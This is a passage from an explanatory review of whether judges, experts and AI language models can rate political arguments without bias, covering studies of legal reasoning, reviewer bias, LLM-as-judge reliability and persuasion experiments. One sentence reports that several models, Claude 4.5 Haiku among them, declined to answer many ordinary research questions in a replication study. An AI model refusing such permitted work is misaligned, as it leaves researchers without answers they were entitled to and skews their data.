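| Law students | 8 | 15 | 12 (±14) |
| Lawyers | −1 | 5 | 2 (±14) |
| Judges | −6 | −5 | −5 (±12) |

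Judges and lawyers with different outlooks also mostly reached the same verdicts. Clear majorities of both groups decided that the water containers were not debris and that the officer had broken the law, whichever version they read.

These results make a large political effect on the judges very unlikely, but a small one is still possible. The researchers calculate that the judges' answers were about 20 times as probable if the true effect was zero as if it was 10 points, but less than three times as probable as if it was 5 points. The lawyers' answers fit no effect and a 5-point effect about equally well. The student result is weaker still, since the interval includes both no effect and an effect as large as the public's.

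Kahan and colleagues attribute the judges' resistance to what the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called "situation sense", a trained ability to recognise which features of a case matter legally. They compare it to the way strong chess players see at a glance which positions are promising. General intelligence is a less likely explanation. Judges score above average on a standard test of reflective thinking, but in studies that Kahan and colleagues cite, people who were better at analytic reasoning were more politically divided over issues such as climate change.

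Selection could also explain the judges' results, because people who are unusually good at setting aside their politics may be more likely to choose a legal career or to succeed in it. The students' intermediate position fits the idea that training makes the difference, but showing this would require a study that follows the same students into practice.

### Does it carry over to political arguments?

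The judges who agreed about the water containers disagreed along cultural lines about the risks of climate change and of legalising marijuana. They had political views like everyone else's and kept them out of their legal reasoning only. So experts who are neutral on questions within their profession may not be neutral on other questions.

Political arguments are also harder to rate because raters disagree about what is irrelevant. Lawyers accept that a defendant's opinions about immigration are irrelevant to what counts as debris, but philosophers have no comparable rule for whether murder rates, what the murderer deserves or the risk of executing an innocent person should count most in an argument about the death penalty.

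In an older experiment, Richard Redding and Dickon Reppucci (1999) showed judges and law students social science research on whether the death penalty deters murder. The students' views on whether such research was admissible as evidence varied with their politics, but the judges' views did not. Both groups' views varied with their politics when they were asked whether the research should be decisive for whether the death penalty is constitutional. Admissibility has professional rules, while constitutionality depends partly on moral judgments. Kahan and colleagues point out that the judges' disagreement about constitutionality therefore needn't have been bias, since the law itself may call for those moral judgments. Rating a political argument is much more like judging constitutionality than judging admissibility.

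Judges who aren't swayed by their politics can still be swayed by other things. In experiments by Andrew Wistrich, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Chris Guthrie (2015), judges more often accepted a medical marijuana defence from a married accountant with three children than from an unemployed 19-year-old on probation. The judges' politics made no difference. Kahan and colleagues object that the accountant had severe pain from bone cancer while the young man had occasional mild seizures, so the judges had a reason under the statute to treat them differently.

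Outside law, some evidence suggests that scientists judge arguments in their own field better than beginners do. Muenchow and colleagues cite a study by von der Mühlen and others in which psychological scientists did better than first-year psychology students at judging the plausibility of informal arguments and detecting fallacies. The Psychologist, reporting on the same research, attributed this to the scientists' ability to put aside what they already knew, but added that it would be interesting to know how far the skill extends to other topics. An expert who can find fallacies in psychology papers might do equally well with an essay on abortion, or might lose much of the advantage when they care about the conclusion.

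### Reviewers, economists and graders

Experts' politics seem to affect some judgments their profession expects them to make impartially. For *Publish or Politic* (1975), Abramowitz, Gomes and Abramowitz asked psychologists to review a short manuscript comparing the mental health of student protesters and other students. The manuscript had two versions, identical except that one reported that the protesters were healthier and the other that they were less healthy. More liberal reviewers thought the paper more publishable, and its statistics more adequate, when it reported that the protesters were healthier. Less liberal reviewers gave the two versions similar ratings.

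Some of this difference could be rational, since a reviewer with good reason to think that activists are well adjusted may suspect an error when a study finds the opposite. But it is harder to see why the study's result should make the same statistical procedure less adequate.

Ceci, Peters and Plotkin (1985) sent similar research proposals on hiring to university ethics committees. The committees approved proposals to study discrimination against white men less often than proposals to study discrimination against minorities. This too suggests that political content affects professional decisions, though an ethics committee may consider a study's social consequences as well as the quality of its reasoning. Both experiments are several decades old and are weak evidence of how large such effects are among reviewers today.

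In a much larger experiment, reported in *Who Said or What Said?* (2023), Mohsen Javdani and Ha-Joon Chang asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how far they agreed with statements by well-known economists. The researchers randomly attributed each statement to a mainstream economist, to a less mainstream one with a different ideology, or to nobody. Participants agreed less when the supposed author was outside the mainstream, and this effect was much larger for economists on the right than for those on the left. Yet 82% of participants said a statement should be judged only by its content.

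On the Bayesian account, people can rationally use the source of a claim as evidence about it. Javdani and Chang argue that their economists were not doing this. If they had been, specialists should have relied less on the name than non-specialists, and economists should have been less confident when they saw no name, but neither happened. This counts against the rational explanation but doesn't rule it out, because economists with different politics may also have had different experiences of whose work to trust. The participants rated statements without supporting arguments. Someone who reads a full argument has more to go on than a name, so the effect on ratings of arguments might be smaller.

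Politics can also affect what experts find in their own research. In *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, George Borjas and Nate Breznau (2024) analysed an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams worked independently on the same data to test whether immigration affects public support for social welfare programmes. The teams estimated 1,253 statistical models between them. The researchers had stated their views on immigration policy beforehand. Teams that favoured immigration reported more positive effects on average, and teams that opposed it reported more negative ones. The teams chose different models, and Borjas and Breznau conclude that ideology affected the estimates through these choices.

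The teams' views were not randomly assigned, and researchers may have formed their views on immigration partly from earlier research. Few of the teams opposed immigration, which makes the comparison less certain. In an earlier analysis, Breznau and many co-authors also found that the teams' beliefs and recorded decisions left most of the variation between results unexplained.

The researchers also scored one another's methods, and those scores are more encouraging for the idea of using experts to rate arguments. Most of the reviewers were friendly to immigration, but they gave lower scores to teams with strong views in either direction than to moderate teams. If they had simply favoured their own side, they would have marked down the teams opposed to immigration and rewarded its strongest supporters. So experts whose own work shows political bias may still be able to recognise weak methods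 in other people's work, at least when they share technical standards for judging them.

Studies of grading offer limited evidence on this question. In *Partisan Grading* (2012), Talia Bar and Asaf Zussman used voter registration records to identify Republican and Democratic professors at an elite American university. Compared with Democrats, Republicans gave a wider spread of grades and gave black students lower grades relative to white students. Bar and Zussman did not examine whether professors gave higher marks to work whose conclusions they agreed with, so their results aren't evidence of an agreement effect.

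When experts' ratings are averaged, a rater who uses the whole scale has more influence on the final ranking than one who gives nearly everything a middling score. If raters on one side tend to spread their scores more, their opinions will count for more even in a panel with equal numbers from both sides. Researchers can remove this effect by rescaling each person's scores to have the same spread.

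Paul Musgrave and Mark Rom tested for political bias in grading more directly in *Fair and Balanced?* (2015) by varying the political signals that graders of student essays received. They found little evidence of partisan bias. Graders mark to a common standard and expect students to challenge unfair marks, which may help explain why they did better than the journal reviewers of 1975. The signals may also have been too weak to provoke much reaction.

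### Where philosophers split and where they lean

Philosophers evaluate moral arguments as part of their job, but many have firm views on the conclusions, and these views are not evenly distributed. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed 1,785 philosophers, mostly at English-speaking departments, for the 2020 PhilPapers Survey. The table shows the approximate percentages who accepted or leaned towards each view. The remaining respondents were undecided or gave other answers.

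| Question | Most popular view | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Is it permissible to eat animals and animal products? | Both, 48% | Animal products only, 26%; neither, 18% |
| Is capitalism or socialism preferable? | Socialism, 53% | Capitalism, 30% |
| Is capital punishment permissible? | No, 75% | Yes, 18% |
| Is first-trimester abortion permissible in ordinary circumstances? | Yes, 82% | No, 13% |

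Philosophers are split on eating animals. A researcher who recruits five of them to rate arguments about it may, by chance, get mostly meat-eaters or mostly vegetarians and vegans. If the two camps were equally common, a random panel of five would divide 4–1 or 5–0 in about 38% of cases. A second panel of five could give the same arguments noticeably different scores. A panel of a hundred randomly chosen philosophers would largely solve this problem because it would almost certainly include many from each camp, but the average score for an argument might then match hardly anyone's opinion.

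Among philosophers who take a side on capital punishment, about 81% think it impermissible, so a random panel of five of them would consist entirely of opponents about a third of the time. Recruiting more philosophers gives the minority some representation but leaves the lean unchanged. If most philosophers apply a stricter standard to arguments for the death penalty, the panel's average ratings will reflect that.

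This lean is also hard to detect from the ratings, because a panel of abolitionists, like any like-minded panel, can have high reliability just because its members share a view. Choosing equal numbers of raters from each side would help, but on abortion it would give the 13% of philosophers on one side as much influence as the 82% on the other. Whether that is fair depends on why so many philosophers agree.

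### Is a lean a bias or evidence?

A lean among experts can be read as a sign of bias. People with certain values may be more likely to enter a profession, and its members may be more willing to hire and publish those who agree with them. In the first PhilPapers survey, in 2009, more than 70% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards belief in God, compared with about 15% of philosophers as a whole. This might be evidence for the specialists' conclusion, since they know the arguments best. But people who already believe in God are also more likely to spend a career studying those arguments, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

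On the other reading, experts lean one way because that side has the better arguments. Most biologists accept evolution, and a panel made up of half creationists would be a worse judge of arguments about fossils. Philosophers who have spent years thinking about the death penalty may likewise have noticed problems that other people miss. Their agreement would then be some evidence that the death penalty is wrong, at least if such questions have correct answers.

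The strength of that evidence depends on whether the experts reached their views independently. Suppose an expert has a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no moral question, and eight experts out of ten say yes. If their errors are independent, the likelihood ratio is (0.6/0.4)⁸ × (0.4/0.6)², or about 11, and someone who was undecided should become about 92% confident that the answer is yes. Now suppose the eight all took their view from the same teacher, who also had a 60% chance of being right, and the other two are contrarians whose answers carry no information. The ratio is then only 1.5, and the undecided person should move to 60%. Members of a profession read the same books and often train in the same departments, so their agreement usually deserves less weight than it would if they had formed their views independently.

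A panel of experts can be right about the death penalty and still misjudge a particular argument about it. "Executions are wrong because my neighbour opposes them" is a bad argument even if executions are wrong. An expert who raises its score because the conclusion is true is rating the conclusion instead of the argument. Researchers can ask experts directly what they think of the death penalty. Researchers who also treat the inflated scores as evidence against the death penalty count the experts' opinion twice.

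Experts' political leanings can properly affect an argument's score through their views of its premises. If most philosophers have found good objections to the claim that murderers deserve to die, they should give low scores to arguments that depend on it, and the scores should be just as low when they like the conclusion. An expert who accepts the claim in an argument for long prison sentences but rejects it in an argument for execution needs to explain the difference. There may be a good explanation, for example that life imprisonment is enough to give murderers what they deserve. If there isn't, the low score for the death penalty argument probably comes from disagreement with its conclusion.

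## Can AI models serve as neutral raters?

Human raters tend to favour their own side, and a panel of experts may share a bias that none of them notices. A language model belongs to no party and faces no pressure from colleagues, so some researchers now use one as the rater instead. Models are also cheap enough to rate more arguments than would be practical with people. *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) used 22 models to place 23,228 arguments from the BBC debate programme Question Time on a scale from left to right. Each model rated every argument five times, producing about 2.5 million ratings. Checking a small sample of the results took more than 1,500 crowd workers.

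A neutral rater would have to give stable scores, match careful human judgment and treat both political sides alike. A model can do any one of these without the others, so each needs separate evidence.

### How a model rates an argument

The researcher writes a prompt that includes the argument, the standard for judging it and the answer format. With single scoring, the model scores one argument at a time, for example 7 out of 10. With pairwise comparison, it compares two arguments on the same topic and answers "A", "B" or "tie". A model's answers vary somewhat at random, so researchers often repeat the prompt several times and take the average or the majority answer.

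Turning pairwise choices into scores takes a further step. A common method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each argument i a strength γᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

An argument with a strength of 3 should therefore beat one with a strength of 1 in 75% of comparisons. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the choices. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) used this method with twelve models that anyone can download. The models compared 13,952 pairs, drawn from 1,271 arguments on 20 topics, three times. They judged logic, rhetoric and dialectic separately.

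How arguments are presented to a model can affect its ratings. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of messages from a Reddit forum where users say which replies changed their minds. The models favoured the second message regardless of its content, so the researchers abandoned pairwise comparison and had models score each message separately. With a simple prompt, five models gave the higher score to the message that had changed the user's mind only 54–57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, this tests how well models predict persuasiveness, and a good judge of quality might also fail it, since a reply can persuade a particular reader for reasons unrelated to its quality.

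### Does a model agree with itself?

Models usually give the same answer when asked the same question again. In the experiment by Ocampo and colleagues, a model's three runs produced different labels in fewer than 7.75% of cases. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) defines a "flip rate" as the share of runs that differ from the model's most common answer. A model that picks A in seven runs out of ten has a flip rate of 0.3.

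A model can have a low flip rate without reading the arguments. If it always picked the second one, its flip rate would be 0. Two of Ocampo's models, Olmo2-7B and Mistral-22B, came fairly close to this. They chose the second argument more often than the first for every prompt and every quality they judged, and their rankings had almost no correlation with the human rankings.

A good test of a model's neutrality is to change something that shouldn't affect its verdict. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reversed the order of the two texts in each pair. The weakest model changed 32% of its verdicts, and one of the strongest, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7%. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) changed the name of the supposed author. Grok 2 agreed less with texts about politics and international relations when the prompt attributed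 them to a DeepSeek model, even if the attribution was false.

Researchers can easily mistake a model's self-consistency for objectivity when they compare it with agreement among different people. A model may give the same answer ten times in a row, while IBM's ten crowd workers, who had different views, hardly agreed about the quality of arguments. Ten runs of a model are repeated answers from one rater, so the fair comparison would be with one crowd worker who rates the same argument repeatedly.

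If a model adds a point to every left-wing argument's score, averaging over many runs makes the score more precise but does not remove the extra point.

On questions that divide people, a more consistent model can be less representative. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) compared models' verdicts with the spread of human answers to moral, causal and linguistic questions. The models whose verdicts varied least matched the human answers worst, partly because a model that always gives the same answer can't reproduce a 60–40 split among people.

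### Do models agree with people?

Early results were promising. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024) proposed models as a more consistent and less laborious alternative to human raters. Ocampo and colleagues cite the study as evidence that models can assess some aspects of quality effectively. In *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) gave four models 833 political debates from a website whose users had voted on which side argued more convincingly. GPT-4 matched the majority vote in 60.5% of debates, about as often as individual voters did (60.7%). Llama 2 matched it in 24.9%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing between the two sides and a tie.

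Later results are more mixed. The best model that Ocampo and colleagues tested, Llama-70B, made the same choice as a crowd worker on 53% of pairs, compared with 36% for random guessing and 47% for always giving the most common answer. They also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.493, which would normally count as moderate agreement. But random guesses scored 0.286, though kappa corrects for chance and should give them about 0, so the percentages are a safer guide. Only one crowd worker judged each pair, so nobody knows how often a second worker would have agreed, and 53% may be close to the best any rater could do.

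*The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2025) reports the least favourable result. Five professional annotators and four models rated 51 debates, most of them between a person and an AI. They judged, for example, whether the reasons were relevant and how strong each argument was. Agreement between models and humans, measured by a weighted kappa, ranged from 0.0 to 0.6 depending on the model and the question, and the best model averaged about 0.3. The annotators agreed with one another far more closely, at 0.86, after a trial round led the researchers to revise the instructions. Their agreement on who had won was only 0.41.

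De Wynter and Yuan describe the models' agreement with humans as near chance, which fits the worst results better than the best. Other findings cast more doubt on the models as raters. The models named the second player, normally an AI, as the winner in 62% of debates, compared with 37% for the human annotators. This could reflect a preference for the second position or for text written by AI. The models' scores were also less consistent with their choice of winner. Humans chose the player whose arguments they gave the most points 73% of the time, while models did so 55% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 only 35%.

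Models often agree more with one another than with people. Qwen2.5-7B made the same choice as Llama-70B on 72% of Ocampo's pairs and the same choice as the crowd workers on 50%. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in AI-written legal arguments. The judge models consistently ranked GPT-4o's arguments as the least persuasive, but neither of two human experts ranked them last. The experts are a weak standard, though, because they agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, and about 90 agreements would be expected by chance.

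How closely models match human raters also depends on the task. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, reran political experiments with ten models in place of the participants. In two of the experiments, people had rated arguments for and against policies such as oil drilling and tax cuts. In the first, the ratings of six of the seven models that gave enough answers correlated moderately with the human ratings, between 0.38 and 0.52. In the second, no model's ratings correlated significantly with the human ratings. Several models also declined to answer many questions, and Claude 4.5 Haiku gave too few answers in every experiment. Refusals often depended on what information the prompt contained, so ignoring the missing ratings may distort the sample.

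How well a model matches human raters also depends on how much the raters agree with each other. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a set of conversations. On the roughly one quarter of turns where all five agreed, a model's yes-or-no verdict agreed with theirs at 0.93. The match got worse as the people disagreed more. A model's good record on easy cases is therefore weak evidence that it can rate arguments on abortion or the death penalty well.

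Most of these studies used models that are now well behind the best ones. Current models may do better, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that more accurate judges were also less affected by order. The best models might also match human ratings more closely, but that would not make them neutral.

### Why matching a panel copies its slant

Researchers usually test a model against the average or majority rating of a human panel. If the panel leans to one side, a model must lean the same way to get the highest possible score.

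The invented panel of ten death penalty supporters, whose average rating mostly measured which side an argument was on, shows how large this effect can be. The table gives the correlation between the panel's average and the ratings of two hypothetical models. One model rates arguments purely by their quality, and the other gives high scores to every argument for the death penalty and low scores to every argument against it.

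| | Ten supporters | Five supporters, five opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Model that rates only quality | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Model that rates only which side the argument is on | 0.88 | 0 |

A researcher who picks the model that best matches the ten supporters will choose the one that ignores quality, whereas using the mixed panel would lead to the right choice. Few datasets record the raters' politics, so researchers usually can't tell which kind of panel a model is matching.

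### Do models favour one side?

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews studies in which most leading models gave mildly to strongly left-leaning answers on polarised topics, although the direction varied with the topic. In some of the studies, models also rated left-leaning news outlets as more credible and objective than right-leaning ones.

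A model that gives left-wing answers might still rate arguments fairly, just as judges with strong political views can still apply a statute fairly. But it can tell which side an argument is on. The best of Robinson's models ranked arguments from left to right in nearly the same order as human raters, with an alpha of 0.86. Models, like IBM's crowd workers, seem to identify an argument's side much more easily than its quality.

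Some researchers try to cancel out political leanings by using several models. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges from across the range of models it tested, with Grok 4.1 furthest to the right and GPT-4.1-mini furthest to the left. The judges agreed closely about how left-wing or right-wing a text was, with a kappa between 0.84 and 0.91. Yet they gave an average score of 15.5 to a text that the researchers had written to be balanced, on a scale where positive numbers mean left-wing. The text may not have been perfectly balanced, but if it was, all three judges misplaced the centre and their agreement did not reveal the error.

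Adding more judges helps only if their errors differ. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that majority voting among copies of a model did not generally fix unreliability, because the copies tended to make the same mistakes. If the errors of k judges have a pairwise correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as that of k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. For example, the average of nine judges with a correlation of 0.5 is only as accurate as that of 1.8 independent judges.

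### Testing a model with mirror-image arguments

A more direct test uses pairs of arguments that are as alike as possible except for their political direction. For example, one argument might cite a careful study of forty cities which found that rent control reduced homelessness, and the other an equally careful study which found that it increased homelessness. The model scores each argument separately with the same rubric, and the researcher subtracts the right-wing argument's score from the left-wing one's. If the model is neutral, the average difference over many pairs should be close to 0. A gap in a single pair is only weak evidence of bias, because a lower score may be justified when a finding contradicts most other research.

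No one seems to have published a test of exactly this kind for ratings of argument quality. The closest is by Radharapu and colleagues, who used hundreds of contested questions, some of them political. For each question, a model wrote a short answer for each side, and another copy of the same model judged the two answers. The researchers counted a judgment as neutral if the model gave both answers the same score out of ten or, when comparing them directly, declared a tie.

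All five models were less neutral in pairwise comparisons than when they answered the questions themselves and could call an issue debatable. When they gave single scores instead, they were still less neutral on controversial questions, but the results for moral dilemmas varied by model. So a chatbot that gives balanced answers may still take sides when a researcher uses it as a judge.

This shows that models favour one answer over the other, but not that they consistently favour the same political side. Suppose one model scores the left-wing answer a point higher in five pairs and the right-wing answer a point higher in another five. It never gives identical scores, but on average it has no lean. Another model gives identical scores in five pairs and scores the left-wing answer a point higher in the other five. Counting identical scores would make the second model look more neutral, even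 though it is the only one that leans to one side on average.

The two answers may also have differed in quality, in which case a fair judge should have scored them differently. Models don't necessarily write equally well for both sides. In *Improving Argument Effectiveness Across Ideologies using Instruction-tuned Large Language Models* (El Baff, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2024), models rewrote weak arguments, and an automatic classifier rated the new versions more effective for liberal readers and less effective for conservative ones. But both liberal and conservative human readers preferred the new versions, so the classifier may have been wrong.

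Another check is to hide the political information from the judge. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tests whether models treat two countries in a conflict alike, using another model as the judge to score the differences. Hiding the countries' names from the judge changed its scores only slightly. This is encouraging, but the same check would be hard to apply to ordinary political arguments, because a rater can't decide whether the premises support a conclusion without seeing the conclusion.

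### AI debaters with and against their own positions

A model's own position can also affect experiments in which models both write and judge the arguments. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models 300 moral and other contested questions. They treated a model's most common answer over five attempts as its prior position, and kept the 145 questions on which every model gave the same answer after rewording. The models then debated one another, sometimes defending their prior position and sometimes opposing it. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winners.

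All four debater models won more often when they defended their prior position, even though GPT-5-chat generally preferred the arguments they wrote against it. GPT-5-chat compared arguments that the same model had written for each side, and found the ones against the model's prior position clearer and more relevant, with more evidence cited.

Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against one's beliefs may take more effort and produce more elaborate arguments, as lying sometimes does in people, though they doubt how far the comparison extends to AI. A simpler explanation for the debaters' victories is that the judge already agreed with them. In one format, the judge ruled on each question 24 times, with different debaters and with the sides swapped, and gave its more common answer about 84.5% of the time. Random rulings would have produced a figure of about 58%. Carro and colleagues conclude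 that the judge's prior beliefs probably played a substantial role, although some positions may be easier to defend.

The two measures also used different judges and different questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the winner of a whole debate, while GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments on qualities such as clarity. The gap between persuasiveness and rated quality could therefore come from the arguments, the judges or the questions. None of the judges were human, so the experiment can't show which arguments would have persuaded people.

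## How have persuasion experiments made strong and weak arguments?

Psychologists have compared "strong" and "weak" arguments in experiments since the 1970s, although neither human raters nor AI models provide a dependable standard of argument strength. These experiments are known as strong-weak manipulations. The best-known method of choosing arguments for them comes from the American psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, who needed such arguments to test a theory of persuasion.

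### The elaboration likelihood model

Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, assume that people want to hold correct attitudes but can't examine every message they receive. In what they call the central route to persuasion, people who are both willing and able to think about an issue examine the arguments, and change their minds if their thoughts about the message are mostly favourable. In the peripheral route, people who lack the motivation or the ability rely on simple cues, such as whether the speaker is an expert.

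In the model, "elaboration" means thinking carefully about the merits of an issue. Petty and Cacioppo compare someone who elaborates to a student who knows the material and works through each exam question, and someone on the peripheral route to a student who guesses by the rule that "a" is seldom the right answer. Most real cases fall between these extremes. The model predicts that the more people think, the more their attitudes depend on the quality of the arguments and the less they depend on the cues.

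To test this, researchers need a way to tell whether people are thinking about a message. In 1980 the psychologist Shelly Chaiken gave people messages with either two or six arguments, and the number had more effect on those who were personally involved in the issue. But people can notice that a list is long without thinking about what is on it. Petty and Cacioppo therefore kept the number of arguments the same and varied their quality, which should affect only people who think about what they hear.

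### The comprehensive-exam experiment

*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) tested 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri. The students believed they were rating the broadcast quality of policy proposals recorded for the university's new chancellor. Each heard a tape arguing that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject to graduate.

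Half the students read that the changes would take effect the following year, so they might have to sit the exam themselves, and the other half read that the changes were ten years away. The supposed source was either a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor or a class at a local high school. Half the tapes contained eight strong arguments, and the other half contained eight weak ones.

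The strong arguments relied on statistics and other data. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) reproduces one from the set that Petty and Cacioppo later published. The argument was that average undergraduate grades at Duke University rose by 31% after the university introduced a comprehensive exam, compared with 8% at similar universities without one. The weak arguments relied on quotations, opinions and examples. One was that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

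The table shows the students' average attitudes to the exam as standard scores, where higher numbers are more favourable.

| Exam would start | Strong arguments, expert source | Strong arguments, school class | Weak arguments, expert source | Weak arguments, school class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

When the exam was due next year, students who heard strong arguments scored about 1.1 points higher than those who heard weak ones, while the source made a difference of only about 0.1. When the exam was ten years away, the difference between strong and weak arguments fell to about 0.3 and the effect of the source rose to about 0.7, as the model predicts.

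Another 18 students, who heard no tape, had an average score of −0.18, so some of the large gap between strong and weak arguments may have come from weak arguments putting students off rather than strong arguments persuading them. However, no group scored significantly below those 18, and only the two groups who heard strong arguments about next year's exam scored significantly above them.

The quality of the arguments also affected what students thought of the source. On an 11-point scale, they rated its qualifications at 7.6 after strong arguments and 4.9 after weak ones. The difference between the commission (6.8) and the school class (5.7) was smaller. It was reasonable for students to judge the source this way, since good arguments are evidence that their author knows the subject, but changing the arguments therefore also changed a peripheral cue.

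### How the pretest works

Petty and colleagues chose their arguments by a pretest, which works as follows:

1. The researchers write a pool of arguments for the conclusion.
2. They ask a group of readers to think carefully about the arguments and write down whatever thoughts come to mind.
3. They classify each thought as favourable, unfavourable or neutral. "My degree would be worth more" is favourable to the exam, and "one friend's career proves nothing" is unfavourable.
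4. They call arguments strong if they draw mostly favourable thoughts, and weak if they draw mostly unfavourable ones.
5. They check that the strong and weak messages are equally long and equally easy to follow.

This procedure doesn't require anyone to judge whether an argument is cogent, meaning that its premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient. Petty and Cacioppo acknowledged that they "ignored the specific qualities that render some arguments cogent and others specious".

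### Is the method circular?

The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe objected that the pretest makes the main result true almost by definition. If strong arguments are the ones that draw favourable thoughts from people who think carefully, they will persuade people who think carefully. In 1990 he compared this to discovering that bachelors are unmarried. An experiment in which strong arguments failed to persuade careful thinkers wouldn't count against the model, because the researchers could say that the arguments weren't really strong or that the participants weren't really thinking. He repeated the objection in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion* (1995) and also pursued it that year in a paper with Sally Jackson.

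The bachelor comparison is slightly overstated. The pretest records one group's thoughts, while the experiment measures another group's attitudes, and favourable thoughts need not change attitudes. But the pretest and the experiment measure such similar responses that it would be surprising if their results differed.

Petty and Cacioppo defend the labels as only a tool for detecting careful thought. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether background noise stops people from thinking about a message. Some participants hear strong arguments and others weak ones, with or without noise. If argument strength affects attitudes less with noise, the noise probably interfered with thinking. For this purpose, it doesn't matter why people who think about the strong arguments find them attractive.

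This defence works for the conclusion that Petty and colleagues drew. The pretest didn't guarantee that the gap would grow from 0.3 to 1.1 points when students expected to face the exam themselves, so the experiment showed something about personal relevance. But the defence doesn't support the further conclusion that people are reason-responsive, in the sense that better reasons change their attitudes more. That conclusion requires a standard of argument quality that is independent of people's reactions.

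O'Keefe thought the strong exam arguments probably persuaded because they were better. They had more relevant evidence, for instance, and promised more desirable benefits. But he pointed out that nobody could establish this without an independent standard. He later argued more generally that researchers should define differences between messages by the messages' features rather than their effects.

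### Building quality from stated criteria

Specialists in argumentation have lists of questions for testing each common type of argument. For an argument that a policy would have good consequences, they ask whether the policy would produce those consequences and whether they are desirable. For an appeal to an expert, they ask whether the person is an expert on the subject. A researcher can write a strong argument that passes these tests and a weak one that fails some of them, without asking anyone how convincing the arguments are.

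*A Normative And Empirical Approach* used such a list to check Petty and Cacioppo's arguments. Two judges, one of whom taught argumentation, analysed all eighteen published arguments for the exam. In the 2002 study, 25% of the answers for the weak arguments were negative, compared with 3% for the strong ones. The strong arguments did better both on whether the exam would have the promised effect and on whether that effect was desirable. But the judges also found weaknesses in the strong arguments, noting that the rise in grades at Duke could have other explanations, such as students no longer wasting time on irrelevant subjects.

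So the arguments rated strong in the pretest were also better by an independent standard. This is reassuring about the exam arguments, but it doesn't show which differences the students noticed. In 1988 Charles Areni and Richard Lutz had asked participants about the same arguments. The participants thought the strong and weak arguments differed only in how desirable the consequences were, not in how likely the exam was to produce them.

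The researchers behind the 2002 study therefore ran an experiment in which only the evidence varied. Sixty students at the University of Nijmegen read three arguments for an oral final exam. In every version, the exam would raise grades, improve teaching and lead to higher starting salaries. The weak version added a flaw to the support for each claim:

| Claim | Flaw in the weak version |
|---|---|
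| Grades rose after a university introduced the exam. | The university had replaced all its lectures with tutorials over the same period. |
| The exam improved teaching. | The source was a teacher praising the improvement in teachers' own work, instead of the education ministry. |
| Graduates earned higher starting salaries. | The only example was a hotel and catering school, instead of two universities. |

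The flaws made no detectable difference to attitudes, even among students who had read that their own university would introduce the exam the following year. With only 15 students in each of the four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. But the students also wrote down 302 favourable or unfavourable thoughts about the proposal, and only two mentioned any of the flaws.

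Demir and Hornikx found more encouraging results in 2022 when they combined experiments from France, Germany, India, the Netherlands and Turkey. Arguments that met such criteria were modestly more persuasive on average than arguments that didn't, with a correlation of about 0.2. But researchers in this tradition have often used claims that few people feel strongly about, such as that playing computer games improves one's sense of direction, so the result may not apply to abortion.

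### Weak arguments that are really counterarguments

*The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* (Hoeken, Hornikx and Linders, 2020) examined the weak arguments that researchers had used in their studies. Some mentioned benefits, but smaller ones than the strong arguments did. Others mentioned consequences that were irrelevant to the participants or that the participants didn't want. For example, one of Petty and Cacioppo's weak arguments for the exam was that it would increase students' anxiety.

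For most students, greater anxiety is a reason to oppose the exam. A student who turns against the exam after hearing this argument may be responding sensibly to a good argument for the other side. The resulting gap between the strong and weak groups shows that the students care about what would happen to them, but it doesn't show that they can tell good evidence from bad.

Hoeken and colleagues recommend using stated criteria instead. This lets others see and dispute what the researcher means by "strong" and makes results easier to interpret. But when one of the criteria is whether a consequence is desirable, the researcher still has to decide what is desirable and for whom.

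Obermaier and Koch (2024), in *The paradox of argument strength*, used this criterion in experiments in Germany. A fictional local politician argued for renovating a cultural centre. The strong argument was that new heating and insulation would reduce energy use and air pollution. The weak arguments were about comfort and appearance, such as an extra window in the main hall, softer lighting in the foyer and new tiles on the terrace. Participants rated the environmental argument 4.22 on a five-point scale and the others between 3.13 and 3.33. In a town where most people thought environmental spending was a waste of money, participants might have rated the same arguments in the opposite order, though the quality of the reasoning would be the same.

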